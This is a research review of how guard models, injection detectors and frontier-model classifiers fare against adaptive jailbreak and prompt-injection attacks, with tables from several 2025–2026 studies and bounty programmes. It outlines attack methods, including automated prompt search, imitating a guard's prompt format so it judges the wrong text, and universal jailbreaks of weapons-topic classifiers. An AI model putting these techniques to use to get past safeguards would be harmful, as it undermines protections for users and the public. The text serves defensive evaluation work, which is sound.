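Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in main models with no added guardrail. GPT-5.2 gave harmful replies in 4.7% of cases on average across 16 attack methods, but in 41.8% under the strongest, an automated search that adjusts its prompts as it goes. For Claude Sonnet 4, the average was 11% and the worst case 68%. The average also depends on which methods a researcher includes, so adding useless attacks to a test would make any guard look safer even though the guard hadn't changed.

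Static tests are still useful because they are easy to run and repeat, and a guard that fails one has a real weakness. However, Bassani and Sanchez describe their own test as having only negative predictive power, meaning that it can reveal weaknesses but can't guarantee that a guard will withstand attacks outside the test.

### What an adaptive evaluation has to specify

The result of an adaptive evaluation depends on more than the attacker's access and budget. Hong and colleagues, who reviewed 272 studies, argue that a success rate describes the complete set-up, not an attack or a defence alone. They consider two results directly comparable only if the model, attack, defence, sample of requests, grader and settings all match.

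Alotaibi and Ahmed describe their main experiment in enough detail for a reader to reconstruct the set-up. The defended model was Vicuna-7B, an old open model with weak refusals, and the goals were JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests. The attacker knew which safeguard it faced and began with prompts that already worked on the undefended model. For each request, a genetic search (one that repeatedly keeps and varies its best candidates) ran for 30 rounds with 24 candidate prompts per round. The researchers repeated everything three times with independent searches. An automated grader not used in the search decided which replies were harmful. The attack succeeded on 74% of attempts with no safeguard and on 3% with an eight-billion-parameter guard model checking both prompts and replies.

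An evaluation should state what access the attacker has to each component and what the attacker learns from a failed attempt. Even a bare "blocked" message is useful, because an automated search can discard blocked candidates and keep improving the rest. If the product also reports which stage blocked the attempt, the attacker can work on one stage at a time.

The number of queries matters most in an attacker's budget, but studies count queries differently. Some of the totals that Hong and colleagues recorded include calls to the attacker's own helper model or to a grader, as well as calls to the target. A useful report separates attempts on the live system, which a company can see and limit, from work on a private copy, which it can't. It should also give the computing power or working hours used and say whether the budget applies to each request or to the whole campaign.

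Many automated attacks use a second language model to write prompts, and the choice of this helper can change the result more than the target's defences do. Hong and colleagues ran the same attack on the open model Qwen3-8B with four different helpers, and the success rate ranged from 27% to 61%. The best helper was Vicuna-13B, an older and weaker model that never refused to write the prompts, while GPT-5.2 refused in 14% of attempts. The helpers also succeeded on different requests, so an attacker who used all four would have succeeded on 88% of the requests.

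Measured robustness also depends on the search method. When Alotaibi and Ahmed replaced their genetic search with a model that rewrote its own prompts, the guard's failure rate rose from 3% to 19% on one thirtieth of the budget. Testing a guard against one automated attacker therefore doesn't show that it can withstand another, let alone a skilled person working for several weeks.

**The defence's settings.** An evaluation should report a false refusal rate alongside the attack success rate, as the Prompt Guard result shows, because any classifier can stop every attack by blocking everything. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the adjustable thresholds so that each filter would block 1% of a separate collection of ordinary instructions. The instructions given to a guard model also affect its accuracy. In Young's tests, changing only the template around the text raised the accuracy of Google's smaller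 ShieldGemma from 49% to 69%. Two other guards answered the user's request instead of giving a verdict in 11% and 14% of their responses. A developer has to decide whether to block a message or let it pass when the verdict is missing, and an evaluation should state which.

An evaluation should define what counts as a successful attack, including whether getting past the guard is enough and how complete a harmful reply must be. It should also report the denominator of the success rate and the number of attempts per request.

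### One try and many tries

A static score can mislead badly because small chances add up over repeated attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting a harmful reply, a test with one attempt per request will measure an attack success rate of about 1%, and the developer could truthfully advertise that the system stops 99% of attacks. Yet an attacker who makes 100 attempts on the same request will succeed at least once with probability $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$. That probability passes 50% at 69 attempts and reaches 95% at 299.

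The calculation assumes that every request is equally vulnerable, which is rarely true. If request $i$ has its own chance $p_i$ per attempt, the share of $N$ requests broken within $n$ attempts is

$$
S(n) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[1 - (1 - p_i)^n\bigr].
$$

A test with one attempt per request can give the same expected score to three systems that perform very differently under repeated attack. In each system, attacks on 100 requests have an average success rate of 1% per attempt. If every request has the same 1% chance, about 63 will succeed at least once within 100 attempts each. If ten requests have a 10% chance and the others have none, almost exactly ten will succeed. If one request always succeeds and the rest never do, the number stays at one however many attempts the attacker makes.

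Real systems probably lie between these extremes. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's data, the choice of request explained 69% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, so extrapolating from a single-attempt rate would overstate how much an attacker gains by simply trying again. If the attacker learns from each failure, the same extrapolation can understate the gain. The success rate therefore has to be measured at several attempt budgets. *WARD* (2026) does this for guards that protect web-browsing assistants from prompt injection. An automated attacker that could revise its injections beat the existing guards substantially more often as the number of trials grew.

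Even a perfect score on a small test set can't rule out a damaging miss rate. A guard that misses 3% of attacks has about a 5% chance of catching all 100 attacks in a test, assuming the attacks are independent.

### The grader as a source of error

When there are thousands of replies to grade, researchers usually use a language model to decide whether each one is harmful. Repeated attempts magnify the effect of its mistakes. Suppose a system never gives harmful help, but the grader wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful. If the evaluation counts a request as broken when any of 100 replies is marked harmful, and the errors are independent, it will count about 63% of requests as broken even though no attack succeeded.

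*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses human labels for 6,642 replies from four open models under five attack methods, one of which tries up to 10,000 random variations of each prompt. In one comparison, that method had the highest success rate according to the automated grader, but the lowest after a correction for the grader's false alarms. Stopping at the first "harmful" verdict makes this distortion worse, so the paper recommends collecting several replies judged harmful for each request before counting the attack as successful.

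The title refers to the finding that four widely used graders were right only slightly more than half the time. The labellers saw only replies that another automated grader had already marked as harmful, which left out most plain refusals. Those are easy to grade, so accuracy over all replies would be higher. Taking a vote among the graders did not solve the problem, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. One of the four was Llama Guard 3, which is itself a guardrail classifier. If the guard and the grader in a guardrail study make similar mistakes, the grader may also fail to count an attack that gets past the guard.

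Graders can err in the other direction too. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared graders with human majority votes on 596 replies. The relevant measures are precision $P$, the share of replies marked harmful that really are, and recall $R$, the share of harmful replies that the grader marks. If a fraction $h$ of the replies is truly harmful, the grader reports a rate of

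$$
\hat{h} = h\,\frac{R}{P}.
$$

A classifier trained for grading had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it overstated the share of harmful replies by about 17%. Three general chat models had precision between 0.81 and 0.94 but recall between 0.06 and 0.65. Grading the same replies with the trained classifier would therefore give an attack success rate more than ten times that from the chat model with the lowest recall.

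High agreement between graders can conceal a large error. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) tested small graders that researchers can run on a single processor. On one set of replies, graders with eight or nine billion parameters labeled 1.0% as compliant, against a reference figure of 24.8%. A grader that never reported compliance would agree with the reference on about 75% of that set, so the 67% to 83% agreement between the study's local graders and the strongest models is less reassuring than it sounds. The paper therefore recommends that researchers publish the exact grading instructions, the number of replies in each class, and how often the grader contradicts itself.

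The grader's results also depend on which version of the request it is given. Hong and colleagues used the same classifier to grade one set of saved replies twice. It marked 83% to 94% of the replies as harmful when given the attacker's disguised prompts, depending on which helper model had written them, and 3% to 18% when given the original requests. A different grader, given only the replies, marked 27% to 61% as harmful. Without human labels, there is no way to tell which figures are most accurate.

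A grader can give the same input different scores, even when its version is fixed and its randomness setting is zero. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent 6,474 pairs of identical calls to a grader under these conditions. The scores differed in 17.6% of pairs, and in 4.7% of pairs the label changed between "breach" and "no breach". They then graded each distinct reply five times and took the majority verdict.

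The same grader refused to grade 240 of 8,003 replies, apparently because of their content. These were full answers, and another grader rated 167 of them harmful. Many evaluation programs would presumably count a missing grade as a failed attack. Doing so here would have lowered the measured attack success rate by seven to nine percentage points for most of the safeguards.

One of the researchers also labelled 618 replies by hand, most of them chosen because the grader had been inconsistent or had refused, and marked 494 as harmful, compared with 402 for the automated graders. Using the human labels instead raised the success rates by at most six percentage points. That error is too small to explain the difference between 74% without a safeguard and 3% with the guard model, but it is larger than the differences among most of the other safeguards, whose success rates all fell between 72% and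 75%.

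## How do open and commercial guard models fare against adaptive attackers?

Adaptive attackers have beaten nearly every guard model that researchers have seriously tried to break, including some that did well in static tests. The broadest evidence comes from Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In October 2025 they published attacks on 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the team's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

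Four of the 12 defenses are guardrail classifiers: Protect AI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's proprietary Model Armor. The other eight rely on protective instructions, further training of the main model, or hidden checks meant to reveal that an injection has taken over.

### One loop, four kinds of attacker

All the attacks repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores each one, and uses the best to write the next batch. The attacks differ in who or what writes the texts.

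Gradient methods need access to a model's weights. The team considers them unreliable for text and used one against only one defence, a protective prompt. In the reinforcement learning method, an attacker model proposes a text, receives the response and a score, and tries again, with five rounds per session. The team ran 32 sessions for each target and trained the attacker model on the results.

The automated search uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, without training it, to write variations on promising past attempts. A second model rates each result from 1 to 10 to distinguish near misses from hopeless attempts. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario.

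The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the assistant's reasoning and actions as it processed their text, but the organisers did not tell them which model they faced or whether it had a defence.

The team attacked each defence with the methods it thought most likely to work, which for the four detectors meant only the search and the contestants. Both used AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark in which an AI assistant works with simulated tools such as email and Slack. An attack counted as successful only if the assistant carried out the hidden instruction, so the text had to get past the detector and make the main model follow it.

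### Results for four injection detectors

The table shows the results of the automated search with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main model. The fixed attack is a standard injection template that comes with AgentDojo. The median query count excludes scenarios where the search never succeeded.

| Detector | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Median queries to first success | User tasks completed |
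|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The static test was most misleading for PIGuard, which stopped the fixed attack every time but still let the adaptive search succeed in 71% of scenarios. Prompt Guard and Model Armor barely reduced the success of even the fixed attack.

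The choice of main model matters too. GPT-5 Mini resisted more injections by itself, and without a detector the search succeeded against it in 75% of scenarios. Prompt Guard left that figure unchanged, while Model Armor lowered it to 56% and PIGuard to 49%. The rate with Protect AI's detector was 81%, but it isn't directly comparable with the 75% because it covers different tasks. The detector sometimes redacted the data the attacker wanted, and the team excluded the tasks this made impossible.

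The contestants did at least as well as the search. On 29 scenarios that both attempted, which included other defences besides the detectors, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one contestant succeeded in each scenario. This comparison favours the contestants because hundreds of people could try a scenario, while the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The search's 69% is therefore best read as a lower bound on what attackers can do.

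### What a less well-equipped attacker can do

The search had access to each detector's confidence score as well as its verdict, and the team set no limit on computing power. Many real attackers lack these advantages. The detector tests also cover only prompt injection, so they provide little evidence about how well guards catch a user's jailbreak.

It is realistic to assume that attackers can see scores from three of the four detectors, because anyone can download Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard and PIGuard and test attacks on a private copy. The assumption is less realistic for Model Armor. The contestants had no scores and still found a successful attack for every scenario, although they could see the assistant's reasoning, which many products hide.

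A limit of a few dozen queries would not have stopped most of the successful attacks on Gemini. The detectors raised the median number of queries from 13 to between 21 and 46, which is still a small obstacle for an automated attacker.

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how a detector's value depends on the number of attempts an attacker gets. They trained small detectors for web-browsing assistants, mostly on injections found on real websites. In static tests, the text detector classified 93% to 98% of pages correctly, depending on the page's format. They also built an automated attacker that revises an injection after each failure. With eight attempts per case, the detector lowered the attack success rate from 79% to 60%. With 64 attempts, it lowered the rate only from 94% to 84%. The attacker therefore succeeded more often with 64 attempts against the detector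 (84%) than with eight attempts and no detector (79%). The detector also flagged about 7% of clean pages.

Attackers who don't know how a defence works do somewhat worse. MELON, one of the hidden-check defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, runs the assistant a second time without the user's request and compares its actions in the two runs. With Llama 3.3 70B as the main model, the search still succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON, and 95% when the team simulated an attacker who knew its design and code.

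### Why ordinary-looking text gets through

Nasr and colleagues say the detectors fail because many successful injections look like ordinary instructions. These injections resemble workplace notes about a policy or a routine step, and they request something the assistant does every day. Sending an email or deleting a file is harmful only if the user wouldn't want it, and a detector can't determine that from the text without its context. A threshold low enough to catch such notes would also block many legitimate ones.

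The detectors already interfered with legitimate work, as the last column of the table shows. Gemini completed 74% of user tasks without a detector but only 39% with either Protect AI's detector or PIGuard. Li and Liu's extra training against false alarms evidently didn't help PIGuard much, presumably because it targeted trigger words rather than the legitimate instructions common in workplace data.

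Prompt Guard hardly reduced the number of completed tasks or successful attacks. The team doubts that detectors like PIGuard would keep their partial resistance if developers tuned them to an acceptable false refusal rate.

### Guards against jailbreaks

Evaluations from 2026 partly fill the gap on jailbreaks. *Red-TTT* (2026) describes an attacker model that trains while it attacks. In one experiment, Llama 3 8B was the main model and one of three guards screened its inputs. When a guard flagged a prompt, the attacker received an empty response, which signaled that the attempt had failed, but it never received a score.

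| Input guard | Untrained attacker | Many samples from the untrained attacker | Attacker trained against the guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 64.5% | 77.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6% | 50.5% | 63% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 4.5% | 45.5% | 59% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 6% | 49.5% | 62% |

The guards lowered the trained attacker's success rate by 14.5 to 18.5 percentage points, a larger drop than Prompt Guard produced against injections. The attacker still got harmful replies to about three in five requests. Most of its advantage over the untrained attacker came from making many attempts, and training added another 12.5 to 13.5 points. Attackers evidently don't need confidence scores to beat these guards, but they need many attempts and, for the best results, enough computing power to train a model.

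In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, Kanwat (2026) tested an attack that needs neither scores nor trial queries. The attacker adds text that imitates the guard's own prompt, which can lead the guard to judge a harmless passage instead of the harmful request. The attacker has to know the layout of the guard's prompt, which is public for open models.

The next table counts only requests that each guard flagged without an attack. One column gives the results for an attack that Kanwat chose before the final tests, which imitates the guard's own format. The last column gives the best result from 52 variants, picked afterwards, so it overstates how well a single untested attempt would work.

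| Guard | Harmful requests missed with no attack | Flagged requests that passed with the preset attack | Flagged requests that passed with the best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral 3B | 50% | 72% | 99% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 38% | 100% | 100% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 72% | 74% | 100% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 11% | 82% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 44% | 72% | 100% |

The guards mostly weren't obeying instructions in the text. On Shieldstral, a small guard that reads a written policy, a sentence telling it to disregard the request never worked, while the full imitation got all 75 test requests through. When Kanwat made the substitute passage harmful too, Shieldstral flagged every text, which suggests it was judging the substitute instead of the request. This explanation fits Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard best. ShieldGemma let through about as many texts when the substitute was harmful,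 so something else must have confused it. Kanwat tested only whether texts got past the guard, not how a main model behind it would respond.

An attacker may not need to test the guardrail it wants to beat. *JevAdvBench* (2026) includes a case study of an open-source gateway that screens traffic between users and a language model using Jev, a model trained to give calibrated scores. The gateway rejects a message if Jev rates it 2 or higher, on a scale from 0 to 3, for jailbreaking, harmful content or secrets. The gateway blocked a well-known jailbreak but let through a reworded version, which came from attacks on Jev with a different question and had never been tried on the gateway before. This is a single case, and the attacker had access to Jev itself, but it suggests that a company gains little by hiding its settings if attackers can query the same underlying model elsewhere.

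### Does retraining help?

The obvious response to a new attack is to add it to the training data, as Kanwat did with Shieldstral. He trained the guard to score a whole text at least as high as the original guard had scored its most harmful part. He then tested it on kinds of imitation and substitute passages that had not appeared in training. Retraining cut the share of attacked inputs that passed the guard from 75% to between 0.8% and 1.6%, depending on the training run.

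He then attacked the retrained guard with knowledge of the defence, using 50 harmful requests that the guard flagged when they stood alone. An automated search that could see the guard's score and query the guard up to 300 times per request got 47 of them through. A gradient method succeeded on all 20 requests he tried it on, bringing the total that got through to 49. Surrounding the untrusted text with special markers that an attacker can't reproduce reduced the search's successes from 47 to 34, though this rests on one training run for each version.

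Trying variants without using the score to guide the search worked far less well, getting only four requests through across more than 650 forms of the attack. The guided search probably did better partly because it could also draw on 500 ordinary user prompts, and every success used one of them. Most of its successes also arranged the added text in a way found in fewer than 2% of the attacked training examples.

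For 26 of the 47 requests, the search could also succeed by adding only ordinary harmless text, without imitation. Retraining had largely fixed the known weakness, but the guard had others that the training did not address.

The repair did little harm to Shieldstral's ordinary performance, which was already poor. The guard caught 47% of harmful texts before retraining and about the same share afterwards. Other guards were harmed more. On Llama Guard 3 1B, the same method cut the success rate of unfamiliar variants from 82% to 2.5%, but the guard then flagged 22.5% of harmless texts that carried a harmless imitation, up from 2.4%.

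Kanwat also tried a simpler method, training Shieldstral on the same examples with plain "harmful" and "harmless" labels. It resisted the known attacks just as well, but it then let through more than 90% of texts in which the harmful content was in the added part. It had apparently learned to ignore anything that followed an imitation.

Two of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke show the same limits in models that are themselves trained to resist attack. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, which the adaptive search raised to 96%. Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks, failed every time against the reinforcement learning attack. The team points to earlier work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed. Generating new attacks against the current model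 throughout training did make those classifiers meaningfully more robust, but only to the kinds of attack used.

*WARD* trains a guard for web-browsing assistants against an attacker model. The attacker revises its injections until they get past the current guard, a separate check discards any that are no longer plausible attacks, and the guard then trains on the rest.

The variety of the generated attacks matters, as *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) shows for a small main model trained on such attacks. The attacker's examples clustered around two templates because its training rewarded the first wording that worked reliably. A model trained on those examples learns to resist the two templates but remains vulnerable to other attacks.

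Retraining can at least be fast. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a largely automated system that has updated the Chinese company Sangfor's guardrail since April 2026. It starts from at least 30 examples of a new threat, generates about 4,000 training samples and delivers a new version in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without engineers taking over.

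The team measured success on static test sets built for each threat, so the results don't show how soon someone will find a variant. Kanwat's search needed at most 300 guard calls per request, so an attacker with similar access could probably find the next weakness in much less than a day. Rapid retraining is most useful against people who copy published attacks, because it shortens the time those attacks work.

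### Reports of guards that held

Some developers report much better results. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) prompts a language model to grade each message from 0 to 100, once for maliciousness and once for harmlessness, and combines the probabilities the model assigns to the possible grades. The tests used Llama 3 8B as both the guard and the main model. Three automated jailbreak methods succeeded on an average of 51% of goals with no guard, 43% with Llama Guard checking inputs and 2.7% with SelfGrader. A further attack, aimed at the guard itself, never succeeded.

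The attackers in these tests were fairly weak. One jailbreak method used GPT-3.5 as a helper model and could make at most 200 queries per goal. Another used Vicuna-13B, an older model, but its age alone doesn't show that the attack was weak, since Vicuna-13B outperformed newer helpers in the comparison by Hong and colleagues.

The attack on the guard itself is even less convincing. Zhang and colleagues searched for a string of characters that would make the grade "0" more likely and appended it to jailbreak prompts from a fixed collection. But SelfGrader's verdict depends on the probabilities of many grades under two different prompts, so the search optimised the wrong quantity. Similar strings made for Llama Guard and another guard hardly helped against those guards either, which suggests the method was weak in general. A search guided by SelfGrader's final score would be a much more demanding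 test.

SelfGrader also did worse when it ran on a weaker model. With Vicuna-13B as both the guard and the main model, and a coarser ten-grade scale, it let through 55% of 1,000 jailbreak prompts collected from the internet, and 25% of the prompts got a harmful reply. Zhang and colleagues warn that future attackers may manipulate the grading prompt or the probabilities.

A filter with a much narrower job held up better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups against an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model and changed its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The filter, which was ordinary application code that checked each reply before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Its developer knew exactly which secrets to look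 for, an advantage that guard models lack.

### The case for keeping detectors

Nasr and colleagues argue that detectors are still useful as one part of a broader defence, because they are easy to add to a product and can block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

Their own results support this more for some detectors than for others. With Gemini as the main model, PIGuard reduced the success rate of the fixed attack from 30% to zero and Protect AI's detector halved it, but both caused many tasks to go unfinished. Prompt Guard and Model Armor made little difference. In the *Red-TTT* experiment, the untrained attacker succeeded only 9% of the time even without a guard, so the guards had few successful attacks to prevent.

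Retraining may help most against such attackers. In one of Kanwat's tests, the attacker added harmless text to each request without having seen any scores. This first attempt got 28% of requests past the original guard but only 6% past the retrained one.

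## How do the classifiers on frontier models fare?

The classifiers on the most capable commercial models have held up much better than open guard models and injection detectors. Most people who attack them fail, and those who succeed usually need many hours. But attackers have found universal jailbreaks for several versions, and in November 2025 an automated attack beat the classifiers on two leading models. Nearly all the evidence comes from the models' developers or from testers who work with them.

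### Anthropic's first tests

Anthropic published its first results in early 2025. For a bounty programme, Sharma and colleagues picked 405 people from 800 applicants to attack a prototype of the Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic had fine-tuned the prototype from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used it to guard the same model. The attackers knew the system's architecture and had two months to find one strategy that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The top reward was $15,000. About 183 people took an active part and worked an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

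None of the participants' 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nine reports did so for more than six questions. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

In the best reports, participants mostly exploited the grading instead of beating the classifiers. They asked innocent-sounding versions of the questions or drew out very long answers, which collected points for general technical content, so many of these answers probably scored higher than their usefulness warranted. But the programme paid as soon as an answer reached half the detail, so participants had little reason to look for anything better.

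The programmer Simon Willison objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks, arguing that a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues justify that focus with a simple model of an $N$-step weapons project. Based on their most successful participant, they assume that the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If partial answers are useless, the chance of getting through every step is $0.6^N$, or about 0.6% for ten steps.

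The model assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult, which the bounty results contradict. There were only four successful reports for the hardest question and more than 30 for the easiest. An attacker who fails at one step can also try another trick or look for the answer elsewhere. Willison's objection therefore has some merit, especially for attackers who already know most of what they need.

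A bigger limitation is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary requests, too many for Anthropic to have sold it. The company then tested more practical chemical-weapons classifiers, fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku, by using them to guard the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet against 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. Anthropic reports that the classifiers cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

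This was a static test. Sharma and colleagues removed prompts that didn't work on a model without safeguards, which raised the success rate without classifiers. They also tuned the thresholds on their own jailbreak collection, which probably made the classifiers look slightly better than they would on new prompts.

The baseline was very different for prompts written by the bounty participants. In a 10% sample, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time without classifiers and 0.5% with the prototype. Even a model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of the prompts, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the classifiers. In both tests, the classifiers stopped roughly 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

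From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. The company counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 messages and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four entrants succeeded in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak. Another entrant's jailbreak was borderline, because the entrant had to type in parts of the answer to the last question and change the jailbreak substantially for some others. The other two used methods that did not meet the contest's definition of universal.

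The bounty and the challenge involved similar amounts of work, but only the challenge produced a universal jailbreak. The prototype's extreme strictness probably explains part of the difference. The challenge also gave participants an automated grader that told them whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic points out that it left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated suspicious users and fixed weaknesses. The challenge was harder than a real attack in other ways, because it lasted only a week and the company did not announce prizes until two days after it began.

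### How long experts need

Hours added up over hundreds of people don't show how long one expert needs to find a jailbreak. The best public figures on that come from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI reports that it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and that the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

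In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) gave the underlying times. His team took about ten minutes on the older model and more than seven hours on the newer one. The team used a public attack it already knew on the older model, so the comparison is partly between applying a known attack and finding a new one. It also covers only one pair of models, and Davies calls the measure rough.

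Jailbreak times also vary widely by subject and company. On one model, the team needed about five hours to jailbreak the biology safeguards but about ten minutes for other kinds of harmful content. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. A company can truthfully report strong safeguards while users post screenshots of its model saying something offensive, partly because the screenshots usually concern subjects that the strongest classifiers do not cover.

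Davies attributes the improvement more to investment in classifiers and robustness training than to smarter models. In a competition his team ran with the security company Gray Swan, models' scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. If he is right, a more capable model will probably not be much better protected unless the company also invests in its safeguards.

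Hours measured in different years are also not fully comparable, because the institute's testers learn from each system they break. A better-equipped team would need less time on the same model, so the 40-fold figure could understate how much the safeguards improved. It could equally overstate the protection against the next generation of attackers. Davies expects attacks to become more sophisticated as defences improve, and thinks developers are still far from stopping dedicated adversaries.

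Some of this testing improves the products. According to OpenAI, the institute began attacking the biology safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in May 2025, as part of a collaboration that continued past any single launch. Davies says his team reported a number of attacks to OpenAI and Anthropic and worked with both companies to fix the vulnerabilities.

### Four versions compared in January 2026

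By January 2026, Anthropic had run bounty programmes on four versions of its classifiers. The first was a pair of separate input and output classifiers, the second a single exchange classifier, the third a cascade of two exchange classifiers, and the fourth a probe combined with an exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever an attack got the model to answer at least six of eight weapons questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. Top rewards ranged from $25,000 to $35,000.

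The table adds 95% confidence intervals, calculated here from the published counts.

| System | Model it guarded | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output pair | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 |
| Cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 |
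| Probe system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 |

The intervals treat each discovery as a rare, independent event, so that the number of discoveries $X$ follows a Poisson distribution with some expected value $\mu$. For an observed count $k$, the interval runs from the $\mu$ at which $P(X \ge k) = 0.025$ to the $\mu$ at which $P(X \le k) = 0.025$. For the probe system, $k = 1$ and the upper limit solves

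$$
e^{-\mu}(1 + \mu) = 0.025,
$$

which gives $\mu \approx 5.57$. Dividing by 0.198 million queries gives about 28 vulnerabilities per million.

All four intervals overlap, so the counts don't establish the ranking the table appears to show. Systems with overlapping intervals can still differ, so a direct comparison is useful. If the old pair and the probe system were equally vulnerable, the old pair would still account for at least 13 of their 14 combined vulnerabilities about 15% of the time, because it received more queries. The probe system's interval would fall below the old pair's only if Anthropic's testers had sent it about 560,000 queries and still found just one vulnerability.

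The evidence of improvement is stronger when the newer designs are grouped together. They had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the old pair. If there were no real difference, a split at least this favourable to the newer designs would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time. Reading the prompt and reply together probably helps, but the counts can't show whether the cascade or the probe improved robustness further.

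Even these calculations overstate the certainty, because queries are not independent trials. Thousands of variations on one idea may all fail for the same reason, and someone who finds a weakness can reuse it in several successful attacks. The amount of evidence therefore depends more on how many skilled people tried and how many different ideas they had than on how many messages they sent.

The programmes also differed. For the cascade and the probe system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions with marking schemes, and paid more for universal jailbreaks. These changes should have made attackers more effective, so the newer systems may be more robust than their rates suggest. The guarded model changed too, but Cunningham and colleagues think this mattered little because the classifiers determine most of the system's robustness.

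Discovery times show a less clear improvement. Four of the 13 attacks on the old pair got every question answered, and their finders reported working 27 hours on average. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. High-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade took an average of 33 hours to find, and the only one in the probe system took 30. Cunningham and colleagues note that the probe system had the longest minimum discovery time. But that minimum comes from a single discovery, and the minimum of 13 times would tend to be lower even if the typical attack were equally hard.

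No participant found a universal jailbreak for the cascade, or for the probe system in an estimated 1,736 hours of work. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty participants had sent the cascade 569,000 queries without finding one. The probe system received only about a third as many queries, so the failure to find a universal jailbreak for it is weak evidence that none exists.

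### An automated attack on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5

In February 2026, the UK institute published an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks for classifiers at Anthropic and OpenAI. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes a search whose only feedback is whether the system blocks each attempt, and which does not need a collection of earlier attacks on the classifier.

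The researchers attacked the versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5's biology classifiers in use on 27 November 2025 and of GPT-5's biology input classifier in use on 6 and 7 November. The Sonnet 4.5 classifiers were probably not the probe system from Anthropic's comparison, because Cunningham and colleagues did not begin a trial of that system on real traffic until 1 December. Even then, it ran in the background without affecting what users saw.

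The scores below are the average share of specific technical details that the answers contained, on biology questions that the search had not used.

| System | No attack | With attack, average | With attack, best of 50 tries per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 25.5% | 39.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with basic follow-up prompting | 0% | 68% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 75.6% | 94.3% |

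These percentages measure the average share of the details that answers contained, not the share of attacks that succeeded. An average of 68% could mean that most answers contained about two-thirds of the details, or that some were nearly complete and others almost useless. The averages for Claude also leave out empty responses, so they overstate what a typical attempt would yield. The two companies' systems faced different sets of questions, so the table doesn't show that GPT-5's classifier was weaker.

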